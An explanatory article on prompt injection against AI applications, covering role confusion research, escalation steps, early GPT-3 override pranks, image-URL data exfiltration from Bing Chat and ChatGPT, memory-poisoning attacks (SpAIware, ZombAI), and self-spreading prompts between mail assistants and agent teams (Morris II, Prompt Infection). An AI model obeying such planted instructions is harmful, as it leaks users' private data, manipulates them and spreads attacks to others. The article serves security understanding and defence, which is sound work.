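# Attacks on the language and reasoning layer of AI systems, from prompt injection to data theft and supply-chain compromise

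## How text becomes a command in an AI application

Developers build chatbots, mail assistants, coding tools and other applications on large language models, which are programs that compute what text is likely to follow a given text. They write the model's instructions in ordinary language and supply the documents or messages that a task requires. Strangers write many of these documents and messages, so anyone who publishes a web page, sends an email or reports a bug may be able to place words in the model's input. The model sometimes acts on those words as if the developer or the user had written them. Attacks that exploit this are usually called prompt injection. The software developer Simon Willison, in his blog series *Prompt injection* (2025), recalls coining the term in September 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases.

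The harm an attack can do depends on what the developer has connected to the model. Willison notes that an injected instruction might make a translation program talk like a pirate, which hurts nobody. The same technique can expose a user's correspondence when the target is an assistant with access to their mailbox. If the target is a tool that publishes software, the attack can affect people who have never used an AI product.

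### One request, from the user's words to the result

When a user types "summarise my new mail" to an assistant inside a mail program, the model also receives a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer has written and the application places in the context window. The context window is all the text the model receives at one time, whatever its source. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), gives the example of a system prompt telling a model that it is a helpful financial assistant and should answer concisely. A mail assistant's system prompt might also list the functions the model may request, such as searching the mailbox, opening a message and sending one.

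The application adds the user's request below the system prompt and passes the whole text to the model. The model can only produce output for other software to use, so it cannot open the mailbox itself. It first outputs a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a function and the values to run it with. In this case, the tool call requests a search for unread messages. Ordinary program code in the application reads the tool call, runs the search under the user's own account and pastes the resulting messages into the context window, below the request. The application then runs the model again on the whole text, which now includes the messages, and displays the summary the model produces.

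Suppose twelve messages came back, eleven from colleagues and one from a stranger. The stranger needed only the user's address, not a password, to get text into the context window. In a hypothetical example from Willison, such a message asks for the latest sales figures to be forwarded to an outside address. That request is now in the same text as the developer's instructions and the user's request. The model may summarise the message like the rest, but it may also produce a tool call that searches for the sales figures and then another that sends them. The form of those calls does not show which sentence prompted them. An application with no further checks runs them just as it ran the search for new mail, and the mail server records a logged-in user searching and sending.

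### Why labels do not settle who wrote what

A chat application stores a conversation as separate messages, each labeled with a role such as system, user or assistant (the model's own output). *Chat templates*, documentation from Hugging Face, a company that distributes models and the software to run them, shows how a template then joins these messages into one string. The template inserts control tokens, special symbols that mark where each speaker begins. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a symbol, the unit in which a model processes text. Different models use different control tokens, and a model performs far worse when it receives the wrong ones, so the labels affect its output. However, an older version of the documentation, *Templates for Chat Models*, describes every language model as working on a linear sequence of tokens, with no intrinsic special handling for roles.

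In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C attributes the weakness to how models process text. A model only predicts the next token and has no separate way of processing data and instructions. Any distinction between the two is one that developers try to add afterwards.

Model makers do this largely by training models to rank system text above the user's text, and the user's text above anything a tool returns, which the model should use as information and never obey. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well models' internal activations reflect these roles. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the labels for five roles (system, user, reasoning, answer and tool output) and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the activations.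 Because only the labels differed, the classifier could learn only their effect on the activations. The researchers then relabelled the users' words in 200 real conversations as tool output and applied the method to four models. The way the words were written affected the classifiers' results more than the label did. On average, the classifiers still gave the words a 76 to 88 per cent probability of being user text, and never more than a 20 per cent probability of being tool output.

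The mismatch also predicted successful attacks. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, Ye and colleagues kept the hidden command constant and varied the text around it. The success rate rose from 2 per cent where the command registered least as user text to 70 per cent where it registered most. Passages further down the context window registered less as system text, and inserting extra system labels did not change this. The classifier results come from models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the researchers leave larger models to future work.

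Models do not obey every command that appears in their input. When Ye and colleagues hid an ordinary fake user command in a web page, most of the models they tested complied in at most 2 per cent of attempts, though one small model complied in 26 per cent. They attribute the resistance to training on familiar attacks rather than to any firm representation of where text came from. If they are right, a low failure rate on known attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist new ones.

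### The layer under attack

The language and reasoning layer is the part of an application where the model interprets text and chooses actions. In the mail example, it starts with the assembled context window and ends with the model's output, such as a summary or a tool call. The mail server, the user's account, the database behind them and the code that runs the tool call are outside it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) divides such systems into seven layers: foundation, cognitive, memory, tool execution, multi-agent coordination, ecosystem and governance. The foundation and cognitive layers are closest to the language and reasoning layer defined here.

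The boundary matters because a defence on one side can work as intended while an attack succeeds on the other. When the assistant forwards the sales figures, the mailbox's password check has worked correctly, because the assistant was authorised to log in. A thief who guesses a database password and copies an AI company's chat logs has carried out an ordinary intrusion. A better-trained model would not have helped, because no model interpreted any text from the thief. Some incidents cross the boundary, such as when an attacker manipulates a model into revealing a credential and then uses it to gain access.

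### Prompt injection and jailbreaking, direct and indirect

Jailbreaking and prompt injection are different attacks, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A jailbreak is input that makes a model do what its makers trained or told it to refuse. The standard example is a request for a dangerous recipe wrapped in a sentimental story, so that the model will answer in character. Prompt injection places text in the context window so that the model treats it as an instruction, and Willison reserves the term for cases where an application joins trusted text to untrusted text. The email about sales figures is an injection. It asks for nothing forbidden and is a problem only because the user didn't write it. A good assistant would have carried out the same request if the user had typed it. Willison therefore warns that a filter built from known jailbreaks may block the sentimental story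 and let the email through.

Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap in practice. Many chat products keep some of their safety rules in the system prompt, so an injection that overrides the system prompt can also work as a jailbreak. NIST therefore groups jailbreaks and injections by the user together as direct prompting attacks.

An injection is direct when the user of the application writes it. For example, a user might tell a translation program to compose a poem instead of giving it text to translate. This mainly puts the developer at risk. An indirect injection comes in content that the application reads, and its writer may have no access to the application. The victim is usually the user. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it for interview.

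*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection and described several ways to deliver it. An attacker can put malicious instructions on a web page that a search later retrieves, send them by email, or place them in a passage that a user copies from a website and pastes into a chat. They can also hide the instructions in an image, or plant a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one. The consequences the paper lists include slanted summaries, hidden advertising, stolen data and messages that spread themselves.

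### Retrieval, memory, tools, agents and MCP

Retrieval means fetching documents or messages into the context window to help answer a request. The application searches for the closest matches and adds them to the user's question. This can go wrong even without an attacker. Willison reports that a system built on the documentation for one of his programs was asked, "What is the meaning of life?" The search, which always returns something, found release notes containing a sample instruction to pretend to be a witty gerbil, and the model answered as a gerbil.

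Memory is text that an application saves outside the context window and loads again in later sessions. *SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, distinguishes memory from the context window for security purposes by how long text persists. Text in the context window typically disappears when the session resets, but an instruction that reaches long-term memory can influence the application repeatedly.

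A tool is a function that the application runs when the model outputs a call to it, such as a web search, a database query, or a command on a computer. A person or company delegates some authority to each tool, for example the right to read a calendar or spend money.

An agent is an application in which the model chooses and carries out actions through tools. NIST describes a loop in which the software prompts the model, processes the output, for example by calling a function, and puts the result into the next prompt. The mail assistant went through this loop once, but an agent may repeat it hundreds of times. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an agent booking a trip to Berlin searches for hotels and reads in a blog that one of them offers a corporate discount through an outside service. It then downloads and runs software the blog recommends, although the user chose neither the blog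 nor the software.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024, is a standard way to connect models to outside tools and data. A developer wraps a service, such as a calendar or a code repository, in a program called an MCP server. The server supplies a list of tools with a plain-language description of each, and the application typically puts those descriptions in the context window so that the model can choose among the tools. Tool descriptions are therefore another kind of outside text. Chu warns that an agent cannot tell a malicious server from a legitimate one, and that a malicious server can hide instructions in its tool descriptions and use them to extract data.

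### Registries, build pipelines and publish tokens

Most programs consist largely of code that their developers did not write. Developers take it from package registries, public collections such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, where anyone can publish or install a package. A package usually depends on others, which have their own dependencies, so a single installation may bring in hundreds. Yang and colleagues point out that common package managers, the programs that download packages, also allow a package to run code during installation. An altered package can therefore cause damage before anyone uses it.

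A build pipeline, or CI/CD, is the set of automated workflows that test, package and publish software. A workflow starts when something happens in the project, such as a change to the code or a new bug report, and then runs commands on a server. It may need a publish token, a credential that lets its holder release new versions of a package or extension. The registry cannot verify who is presenting the token, so someone who copies it can release software under the project's name, and users with automatic updates will receive that software.

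### Five steps of escalation

Attacks through the language and reasoning layer fall into five steps according to how far the attacker's text reaches. Each step depends on a permission the application already has.

1. Control of an answer. The attacker changes what the application tells its user, for example with a false summary or a link to a fraudulent page. The application needs permission only to read outside text and display the model's output.

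2. Access to private data. The attacker's text causes the model to call up confidential mail, files or records. This requires read access to them, which the assistant normally has through the user's account. At this point nothing has left the application.

3. Transmission of that data. The application must have a way to reach the outside world. Sending mail is one. NIST lists less obvious ones: a request to a web address that has the data written into it, or an image that the user's screen loads from an attacker's server. With outside text and private data already present, this completes what Willison calls the lethal trifecta.

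4. Execution of code. The application needs a tool that runs commands or programs, or the right to change a file that some other program will run. The attacker's code then has whatever access the surrounding account or container allows.

5. Reach into software that others install. Here the application needs a publish token, write access to a project's source code, or control over a build pipeline that holds either.

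To estimate the damage, David C recommends assuming that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call, and considering the worst result. By that measure, an attack on a mail assistant that can read and summarise but cannot send, open links or load images stops at the second step, however badly the model behaves.

Attackers do not have to follow the steps in order. In October 2025 Meta published a design rule that allows an agent to work unsupervised if it has at most two of three properties: it reads untrusted text, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. Meta's diagram marked every pair as safe. Willison objected that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data or sensitive systems, and Meta relabeled all the pairs "lower risk". A coding agent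 on a machine with no confidential files can still run an attacker's program, and a build pipeline with a publish token can ship altered software to thousands of people even if it has never handled private mail or documents.

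## 2022 and 2023: overridden instructions and poisoned web pages

The attacks that made prompt injection widely known reached only the first of these five steps, control of an answer. On 11 September 2022 the data researcher Riley Goodside posted experiments on Twitter that used GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2020 and let other companies build into their products. Goodside's prompt asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence from English into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore the request and output a taunt, which GPT-3 did. Goodside then added a long warning that the text might contain instructions designed to trick the model and that it must not follow them, but GPT-3 output the taunt again.

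The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, argued that this was a security flaw and named it prompt injection. Developers were building software by joining a fixed instruction to whatever the user typed, so a user who typed an instruction could override the developer's. Willison also got GPT-3 to print its prompt, which would matter to a company whose product was mainly a carefully written prompt.

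Preamble, an AI safety startup, had privately reported the flaw to OpenAI months earlier, on 3 May 2022, and received an acknowledgement within 30 minutes. Preamble published the correspondence that September in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). The term also predates Willison's post. He has since credited its coining to a tweet of 13 May 2022, in which @himbodhisattva asked whether something like SQL injection, "a prompt-injection attack", would work on services built around GPT-3.

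### Pranks against a jobs bot

The first public target was a Twitter bot run by Remoteli.io, a site that lists remote jobs. The bot used GPT-3 to post cheerful replies to tweets about remote work. On 15 September 2022, users found that the bot would follow instructions in their tweets. They got it to accuse a US senator of being the Zodiac Killer, to threaten to overthrow the president and to reveal its instructions, which were to be positive about remote work "in the 'we' form". Hundreds of people joined in, and the bot soon went offline.

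In its report on the episode, *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022), Ars Technica judged that such an attack would mostly make a bot or its owner look foolish and was unlikely to threaten data. Willison told the outlet that an attack probably didn't matter if only the person using the tool saw the output. This was a fair assessment of most GPT-3 products at the time, which did little but return text. But Willison had also been using GPT-3 to turn questions into database commands, and he warned that untrusted text in such a prompt could be dangerous.

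*Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, submitted in November 2022) tested the pranks experimentally. It distinguishes two aims. In goal hijacking, the attacker makes the model abandon its task and print a chosen phrase. In prompt leaking, the attacker makes it print some or all of the developer's instructions. Perez and Ribeiro wrote a program that assembled attack prompts from interchangeable parts and, according to the *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023), ran the attacks against text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3. Simple handwritten inputs were enough for the attacks to work. The results depended strongly on the delimiters, the characters that separate one part of a prompt from the next.

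GPT-3's output also varied from one run to the next, so an attacker could keep trying until something worked. Perez and Ribeiro found that the more capable models were easier to attack, perhaps because they were better at following instructions of any kind. That result applies to the models of 2022. Companies have since trained their models to resist simple overrides, and most now do.

### The comparison with SQL injection

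SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database. A website might look up a visitor by inserting the name they typed into a ready-made command:

`select * from users where username = '[name]'`

The quotation marks show the database where the name starts and ends. A visitor who types a quotation mark can end the name early and add a second command, such as one that deletes the table of users. The database runs this command because nothing identifies it as the visitor's.

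The standard remedy is a parameterised query:

`select * from users where username = ?`

The question mark holds a place for the name, which the program passes to the database separately. The database then treats anything the visitor types as a value to look up. If the visitor types a quotation mark and a command, the database searches for a user with that name and finds nobody.

In September 2022 Willison hoped that OpenAI would offer something similar, with one field for the instruction and others for data that the model would treat differently. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already took an instruction and an input in separate fields, yet injections in the input still worked. Separate fields do not help if the model then processes their contents in the same way. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) attributes the flaw to this processing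 of instructions and untrusted data in a single context. By April 2023 Willison thought it would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build a true equivalent of the parameterised query on the models then available. Later that month he proposed the Dual LLM pattern, which divides an assistant's work between two models.

Other early defenses also failed quickly. Goodside suggested enclosing the untrusted text in quotation marks, in a standard data format, but another user, Brian Mastenbrook, soon found an input that got around this. Others suggested having a second model check for injections, but Marco Buono showed that the malicious text could also include a message to the checking model, which then reported no injection.

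In a second post that month, *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison quoted the programmer Glyph's explanation that defences against SQL injection correct mistakes in syntax, whereas instructions in ordinary language have no formal syntax to correct. Willison added that a defence which worked 99 per cent of the time would not be enough, because someone would eventually find an input that got through. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* offers a way to estimate how many attempts that would take. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker needs about 1/*p* attempts on average, or 100 where the defence stops 99 per cent. The estimate assumes that the attempts are independent and that the failed attempts go unnoticed.

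### Why the UK's cyber security agency rejects the comparison

In 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre suggested that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) by the security company Malwarebytes. By December 2025 the agency considered the comparison with SQL injection dangerous.

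David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, reports that many security professionals with a background in web applications assume prompt injection is like SQL injection, so they may expect a complete fix. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database handles commands and data differently, but a language model does not. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can usually repair an ordinary one, but David C argues that they cannot fully repair a language model. He says they should limit the likelihood and impact of an attack, and reconsider using a model where the remaining risk is too high.

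*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) raises further objections to equating prompt injection with SQL injection. An injected prompt may arrive as an image or a sound, its effect can vary between runs, and it can use any permission or tool the application has, whereas the paper describes SQL injection as largely confined to the database. This last difference is one of degree, since David C notes that some SQL injections let the attacker run code as the database server. The stronger reason to distinguish the two attacks is that prompt injection has no defence equivalent to the parameterised query.

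Prompt injection and SQL injection still share a cause, because both exploit software that joins trusted instructions to untrusted text. SQL injection first appeared in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. After a decade of breaches, safer default settings and methods made the attack rare. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their applications. Recovery would be harder this time, because language models lack the kind of fix that worked for SQL injection.

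### Poisoned pages, February 2023

In most of the 2022 demonstrations, the application's user typed the attack. In February 2023 Greshake and colleagues showed that, once assistants began to fetch web pages and messages, indirect injection could victimize a user who had done nothing unusual. Brodt and colleagues point out that the attacker's effort no longer depends on the number of victims, because a single poisoned page can affect everyone whose assistant retrieves it.

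Greshake and colleagues built mock assistants on two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and, in a revised version of the paper, GPT-4. The assistants had tools for searching the web, reading and sending email, looking up contacts and saving notes, but these tools returned only prepared material and touched no real systems. The researchers also tested two commercial products, Microsoft's search chatbot Bing Chat and GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types.

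In the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, Bing Chat could read the page the user had open. The researchers wrote pages on their own computers, hid instructions in them where a reader would not see them, and then played the user in chats with Bing Chat. One set of instructions was meant to extract the user's real name. It told the model to be persuasive without raising suspicion, but did not suggest any topics or techniques. In the published conversation, the user asked about the weather, and Bing Chat went on to ask about the user's plans and work. When the user claimed to be a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under their real name. It then offered a link to a supposedly exclusive website, with the name scrambled inside the address.

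Other hidden instructions made Bing Chat offer a fake gift card, deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, and refuse to use The New York Times as a source. To justify the refusal, it searched for evidence and cited an article about the newspaper losing its Twitter verification badge, which had no bearing on the newspaper's accuracy. Bing Chat normally ended a conversation when a user typed a known jailbreak, but it accepted similar text from a web page. Microsoft's filter apparently checked what users typed and what the model produced, but not the web pages the model read.

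The researchers used the mock assistants to test actions that Bing Chat could not take. A mail assistant read a malicious message, looked up the user's contacts and forwarded it to them. Others saved injected instructions in memory or fetched new ones from a mock attacker's server. Instructions in a comment inside a software package could alter GitHub Copilot's suggestions, but they were much less effective when the comment was within a larger program. The researchers could not see how Copilot selected the code it passed to the model, so they left open whether the attack would work in practice.

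These tests showed that the attacks were possible, but Greshake and colleagues did not measure success rates or test whether real users would believe the manipulated answers. To avoid harming anyone, they also kept their instructions off the public web, so they predicted but did not demonstrate that a poisoned page could reach many people through search results. They do cite anecdotes of people who had written instructions for Bing Chat on their own websites. The attacks took little skill. Many of the prompts worked on the first attempt, and the researchers left their spelling mistakes in to show this. They reported their findings to OpenAI and Microsoft.

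### Images that carry data out

In the conversation with the supposed journalist, the user had to click a link before the name could reach an attacker. The security researcher Johann Rehberger found a method that needed no click. He describes it in *Bing Chat*, a 2023 post on his blog Embrace The Red.

Language models often format their answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images. When an answer contains an image, the browser automatically requests it from the image's web address, which can also carry extra text. If injected instructions make the model write an image address on the attacker's server and add part of the conversation to it, the browser sends that text as soon as the answer appears, and the server only has to record the request.

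Rehberger put instructions on a web page and opened it beside Bing Chat. The instructions took effect at once, but the chatbot did not add the image until a couple of turns later. His server then received a summary of the conversation and the page, including a secret he had placed elsewhere on the page. He concluded that an attacker could do the same by putting instructions in a user comment or an advertisement. The attack completed the third step, transmitting private data, even though Bing Chat had no tool for sending messages.

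Rehberger reported the flaw to Microsoft on 8 April 2023. Within a week, Roman Samoilenko had published a similar attack on ChatGPT, which Willison described in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (2023). Samoilenko used a single-pixel image and delivered the instructions by adding them to text that the user copied from a website and pasted into the chat.

On 15 June Microsoft told Rehberger that it had fixed Bing Chat. His tests indicated that the company had introduced a content security policy, which tells the browser where a website may load content from. The browser would now load images only from a few Microsoft addresses, whatever the model wrote. Rehberger could not see the full fix and thought it might include other measures. The policy blocked this method of sending data out, but it did not stop a web page from changing Bing Chat's answers.

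### Why the weakness returned

A content security policy protects only the site that uses it, so every new chat product needed its own protection. Rehberger's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground* reports a variant in another Microsoft product, and his post *Google AI Studio* reports that Google's product had no such policy when he tested it again. When the same flaw turned up in GitHub Copilot Chat in June 2024, Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat* listed five earlier cases: ChatGPT, Google Bard, Writer.com, Amazon Q and Google NotebookLM. As a general rule, he wrote, any chat interface that handles both private and untrusted data and displays Markdown images has this vulnerability. GitHub fixed the flaw by blocking images from untrusted addresses.

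Some developers restricted images but trusted too many addresses. Google's chatbot Bard allowed images from any address ending in google.com. In *Hacking Google Bard*, Rehberger describes how he got around this restriction with Google Apps Script, which lets people run their own programs on Google's servers. One of these programs could receive the data at an allowed address. Bard had recently gained access to users' personal documents, and Willison explained in his note on the attack that the instructions arrived in a Google document shared with the victim. Google said it had fixed the flaw.

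Companies also disagreed about whether the behaviour needed fixing. Rehberger reported it to OpenAI on 9 April 2023, and the company classed it as "won't fix", according to his post *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)*. But in December OpenAI made ChatGPT check whether an image address was "safe" before loading it, though it did not block outside images altogether, Willison reported in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* (2023). Rehberger, in his own post, called the change imperfect but a step in the right direction. A year later the security company Tenable (2025) reported a way past the check, which OpenAI had not yet fixed when Tenable published its findings. Willison also relays a researcher's account that Google classed the same kind of leak in its coding tool Antigravity as intended behaviour.

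In 2025, an attack called EchoLeak exploited the image-loading weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office documents and mail. Image loading was also part of SearchLeak, a chain of three flaws in the same product that The Next Web covered in June 2026, three years after the Bing Chat fix.

### Instructions hidden in images

Images and sounds can also carry instructions into a model. *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection* showed this in July 2023 with LLaVA and PandaGPT, two openly available models that accept more than text. The researchers altered images and recordings so that the models followed a hidden instruction while still answering questions about the content correctly. In one version of the attack, the effect lasted beyond the first answer because that answer contained the instruction and stayed in the conversation history.

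Attacks on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could read images and any writing in them, didn't need such alterations. Willison's *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V*, published in October 2023, collected examples from several people. Meet Patel uploaded a picture of a written instruction to say hello and not describe the image. When Patel asked for a description, the model just said hello. Goodside wrote in off-white letters on a white background, so the picture looked blank to a person. When he asked what it said, the model replied that it didn't know and mentioned a sale at a cosmetics shop, as the hidden text had instructed. A filter that checks only the user's typed words would have missed both instructions.

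Rehberger combined this with the image-loading flaw in ChatGPT. He began a conversation containing private information, then uploaded a cartoon of a robot with instructions in its speech bubbles. The model followed them and wrote an image address containing an encoded summary of the conversation, and the browser sent the summary to Rehberger's server when it tried to load the image. Willison had expected instructions in pictures to work, but he was surprised that OpenAI still let ChatGPT load images from outside servers six months after Rehberger had reported the problem.

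## 2024: instructions that persist, spread and receive new orders

Most attacks in 2022 and 2023 lasted only one conversation. In 2024 researchers planted instructions that carried over into later sessions, made a chatbot fetch new orders from the web, and wrote messages that copied themselves from one assistant to another.

Greshake and colleagues had tried simple versions of these attacks on their mock assistants before 2024, and Greshake's slides for the 2023 Black Hat security conference listed remote control, infected memory and AI worms. In 2024 Rehberger made persistence and remote control work on ChatGPT. Researchers tested worms only in the laboratory, but they produced figures for how quickly such an attack might spread.

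### Two ways to outlast a conversation

An attack persists when the attacker's instructions survive beyond the session in which they arrived. Brodt and colleagues distinguish two forms of persistence. In retrieval-dependent persistence, the instructions sit in something the application searches, such as a mailbox, a document store or a calendar. They have no effect until a search returns them, and that depends on how closely they match a request. A planted message about travel expenses might lie unused for months until somebody asks the assistant about expenses.

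In retrieval-independent persistence, the attacker's instructions are stored in the assistant's long-term memory, called "memories" in ChatGPT and "saved information" in Google's Gemini. The application loads this memory into every new session, whatever the user asks, although the model may not follow the instructions.

Two attacks reported in August 2024 used the retrieval-dependent form against workplace products. The security company PromptArmor found that a message in a public channel could make Slack AI, the assistant in the chat service Slack, leak content from private channels. Rehberger found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot call tools automatically and leak login codes. His attack used ASCII smuggling, which hides text in characters that a model can process but screens usually don't display.

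In most earlier demonstrations, the attacker took what a user had said in a chat or had open in a browser. A workplace assistant can search data stored across a whole organisation, and an outsider or a junior employee can often add to that data. When a colleague with access to confidential material asks a question, one search may bring both that material and the attacker's text into the context window.

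### SpAIware: a false memory that copies every chat

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in February 2024 and extended it to Free, Plus, Team and Enterprise users that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). ChatGPT saves a memory by calling a tool, and Rehberger found that text on a web page could trigger the call. He reported this to OpenAI in May, and the company closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. By then he had shown only that an attacker could plant false information, which might mislead the user in later chats.

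Rehberger then combined false memories with the image-loading flaw he had reported in 2023. OpenAI's check on image addresses ran on the user's device, so every version of ChatGPT needed its own copy. The company had added the check to the website but not to the iPhone app, and the new macOS and Android apps also launched without it in 2024. Rehberger explains the resulting attack on the macOS app in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a post on Embrace The Red.

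The user first asks ChatGPT to read an untrusted page or document. Text in it makes ChatGPT save a memory containing instructions to leak the conversation through an image address, as Rehberger had made Bing Chat do. The image can be invisible. Because the memory loads in every new conversation, the app keeps sending out the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies even after the user closes the page or document.

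Rehberger sent OpenAI a full demonstration in June. His planted text stopped working in July, but he found another version that worked. OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September, and he presented the attack on 20 September at BSides Vancouver Island, a security conference.

The fix stopped attackers from extracting data through images, but they could still use a web page to plant false facts or unwanted instructions in memory. Rehberger advised users to review their saved memories regularly and delete any they did not recognise.

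### ZombAI: a memory that fetches new orders

SpAIware repeated one instruction that the attacker had set at the time of infection. To change the instructions later, an attacker needs both persistence and an assistant that reads outside content. Without persistence, the assistant stops checking for new instructions when the session ends, and the attacker has to infect the user again. An assistant that cannot read outside content can only repeat what it has already stored.

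In October 2024 Rehberger used ChatGPT's memory and web browsing in a demonstration he named ZombAI, which he describes in *AI Domination*. The attack began when a user had ChatGPT open a GitHub issue, a page where people report problems with a software project. Text on that page made ChatGPT save a memory. From then on, whenever the user started a conversation, ChatGPT opened another GitHub issue and followed the order Rehberger had written there. ChatGPT kept copies of pages it had already visited, so he posted each order on a new page and used the memory to track which page came next.

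The orders were harmless. One changed the user's name in memory, and another had ChatGPT's image generator draw a picture based on the false memories. But they showed that someone with no access to the account could call its tools remotely and change the orders at will.

OpenAI had by then closed the route that SpAIware used to send data out. Rehberger looked for web addresses that the check still trusted and found several. One belonged to a Microsoft cloud storage service, where account holders can read a log of incoming requests, including any data written into those requests.

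Rehberger reported all this to OpenAI in early October and later presented it at Black Hat Europe. He recommended that ChatGPT ask the user before saving a memory, that OpenAI close the gaps in its address check, and that ChatGPT stop calling tools automatically once a conversation contains untrusted text. He mentions no change by OpenAI in response in his post. He describes the work as the foundation of a new kind of botnet (a network of hijacked machines under one controller). He did not build one, and each victim would first have had to open an infected page, image or document with ChatGPT.

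That month Rehberger also published a similarly named demonstration, ZombAIs, in which a web page made Anthropic's computer-use agent run ordinary malware that then connected to the attacker. Brodt and colleagues class the two demonstrations separately because in ZombAIs the model only gave the attacker initial access, and conventional software handled the remote control.

### Morris II: a worm for mail assistants

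A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself from one machine to the next. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) presented Morris II, a worm made of ordinary text that spreads between email assistants. They named it after the Morris worm of 1988, the first to spread across the internet.

The infected email contains a jailbreak, an instruction to copy the text into the reply, and a harmful task, such as listing private details from other messages. Suppose the attacker sends it to Alice, whose assistant stores her mail and searches it for context when drafting replies. Bob later writes to Alice about something related. Her assistant retrieves the infected email and drafts a reply to Bob that contains the worm and details from Alice's correspondence. The assistant sends the reply, and Bob's assistant stores it and can then spread the worm to others.

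The researchers tested this on a mail assistant they had written themselves, connected to either GPT-4 or Google's Gemini Pro. The test mailbox held 50 real emails from one author's academic account, half of them received and half sent. Each received email in turn played the part of the new message, and the infected email took its place in the store. The researchers varied how many stored emails the assistant retrieved, from 5 to 50, and calculated the worm's rate of spread as

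`rate of spread = P(retrieved) × P(copied and data leaked)`

When Gemini Pro was given more stored emails, the search was more likely to include the infected one, but the model was less likely to copy the worm and leak data. With 5 to 15 emails, Gemini Pro always did both, but the search returned the infected email only 5 to 10 per cent of the time, so the worm spread about once in every 10 to 20 emails received. With 20 to 30, retrieval became more likely and the worm spread once in every two to five emails received. With 35 or more, the search usually found the infected email, but Gemini Pro copied the worm and leaked data in at most 30 per cent of cases, and the rate of spread fell to about one in ten. GPT-4 handled long inputs better, and the researchers estimated its rate at one in two to five for most numbers of stored emails.

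One academic's mailbox is a narrow basis for such figures. In a revised version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues used mail from Enron, a bankrupt US energy company whose employees' messages are now a public dataset. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that this test used 2,000 messages from 20 employees. The worm infected a new assistant about once in every five emails that the model generated, a rate within the original range.

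The leaked details go to whoever receives the reply, who may be an acquaintance of the victim rather than the attacker. Cohen and colleagues list embarrassing users by exposing their details to acquaintances among the attacker's possible aims. They call the worm "zero-click" because nobody has to open an attachment or follow a link, but it still needs an assistant that stores incoming mail automatically, retrieves it and puts the model's output into outgoing messages. If users read each draft before sending it, many would probably notice a block of strange text and a list of other people's phone numbers.

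A second version of Morris II hid the prompt in an image attachment. The assistant in that test chose its next action based on the model's output, so the image could make it forward the email without waiting for a later search.

To avoid releasing the worm, the researchers did not test it on any existing product, so no vendor had a specific flaw to fix. They reported their findings to OpenAI and Google. Shaikh reports in *AI worm infects users via AI-enabled email clients* that OpenAI told Wired that the attack relied on "user input that hasn't been checked or filtered" and that the company was making its systems more resilient. Google declined to comment.

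Cohen and colleagues proposed a filter, the Virtual Donkey, which compares a model's input with its output and flags suspicious similarities. It caught every worm in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of harmless messages.

*Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) repeated the text attack on Falcon3, an open model from December 2024, and found that it still worked. Later worm research studies agents that can do more than write mail. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) examines how worms spread across different agent platforms in controlled settings, and Rehberger's AgentHopper spreads between coding agents through shared code.

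### Prompt Infection: spread within a team of agents

Developers sometimes divide a task among several agents, each with its own instructions and tools. Often only one agent reads outside documents. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) tested whether an injected prompt could spread from that agent to the others.

The prompt tells each agent to drop its task, do something that suits its role and include the whole prompt in its output for the next agent. It also has a space for data. In the theft scenario, no single agent can carry out every step. An agent that reads a web page picks up the prompt and passes it to an agent with database access, which adds the records. A third agent, which can write and run code, then sends them to the attacker.

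Lee and Tiwari simulated applications running on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The applications had a document reader followed by agents such as a summariser, an editor and a writer. They paired 120 user requests with three kinds of attack (scams, malicious links and manipulated content) and tested data theft separately on invented personal records. For comparison, they used a simpler injection that did not copy itself.

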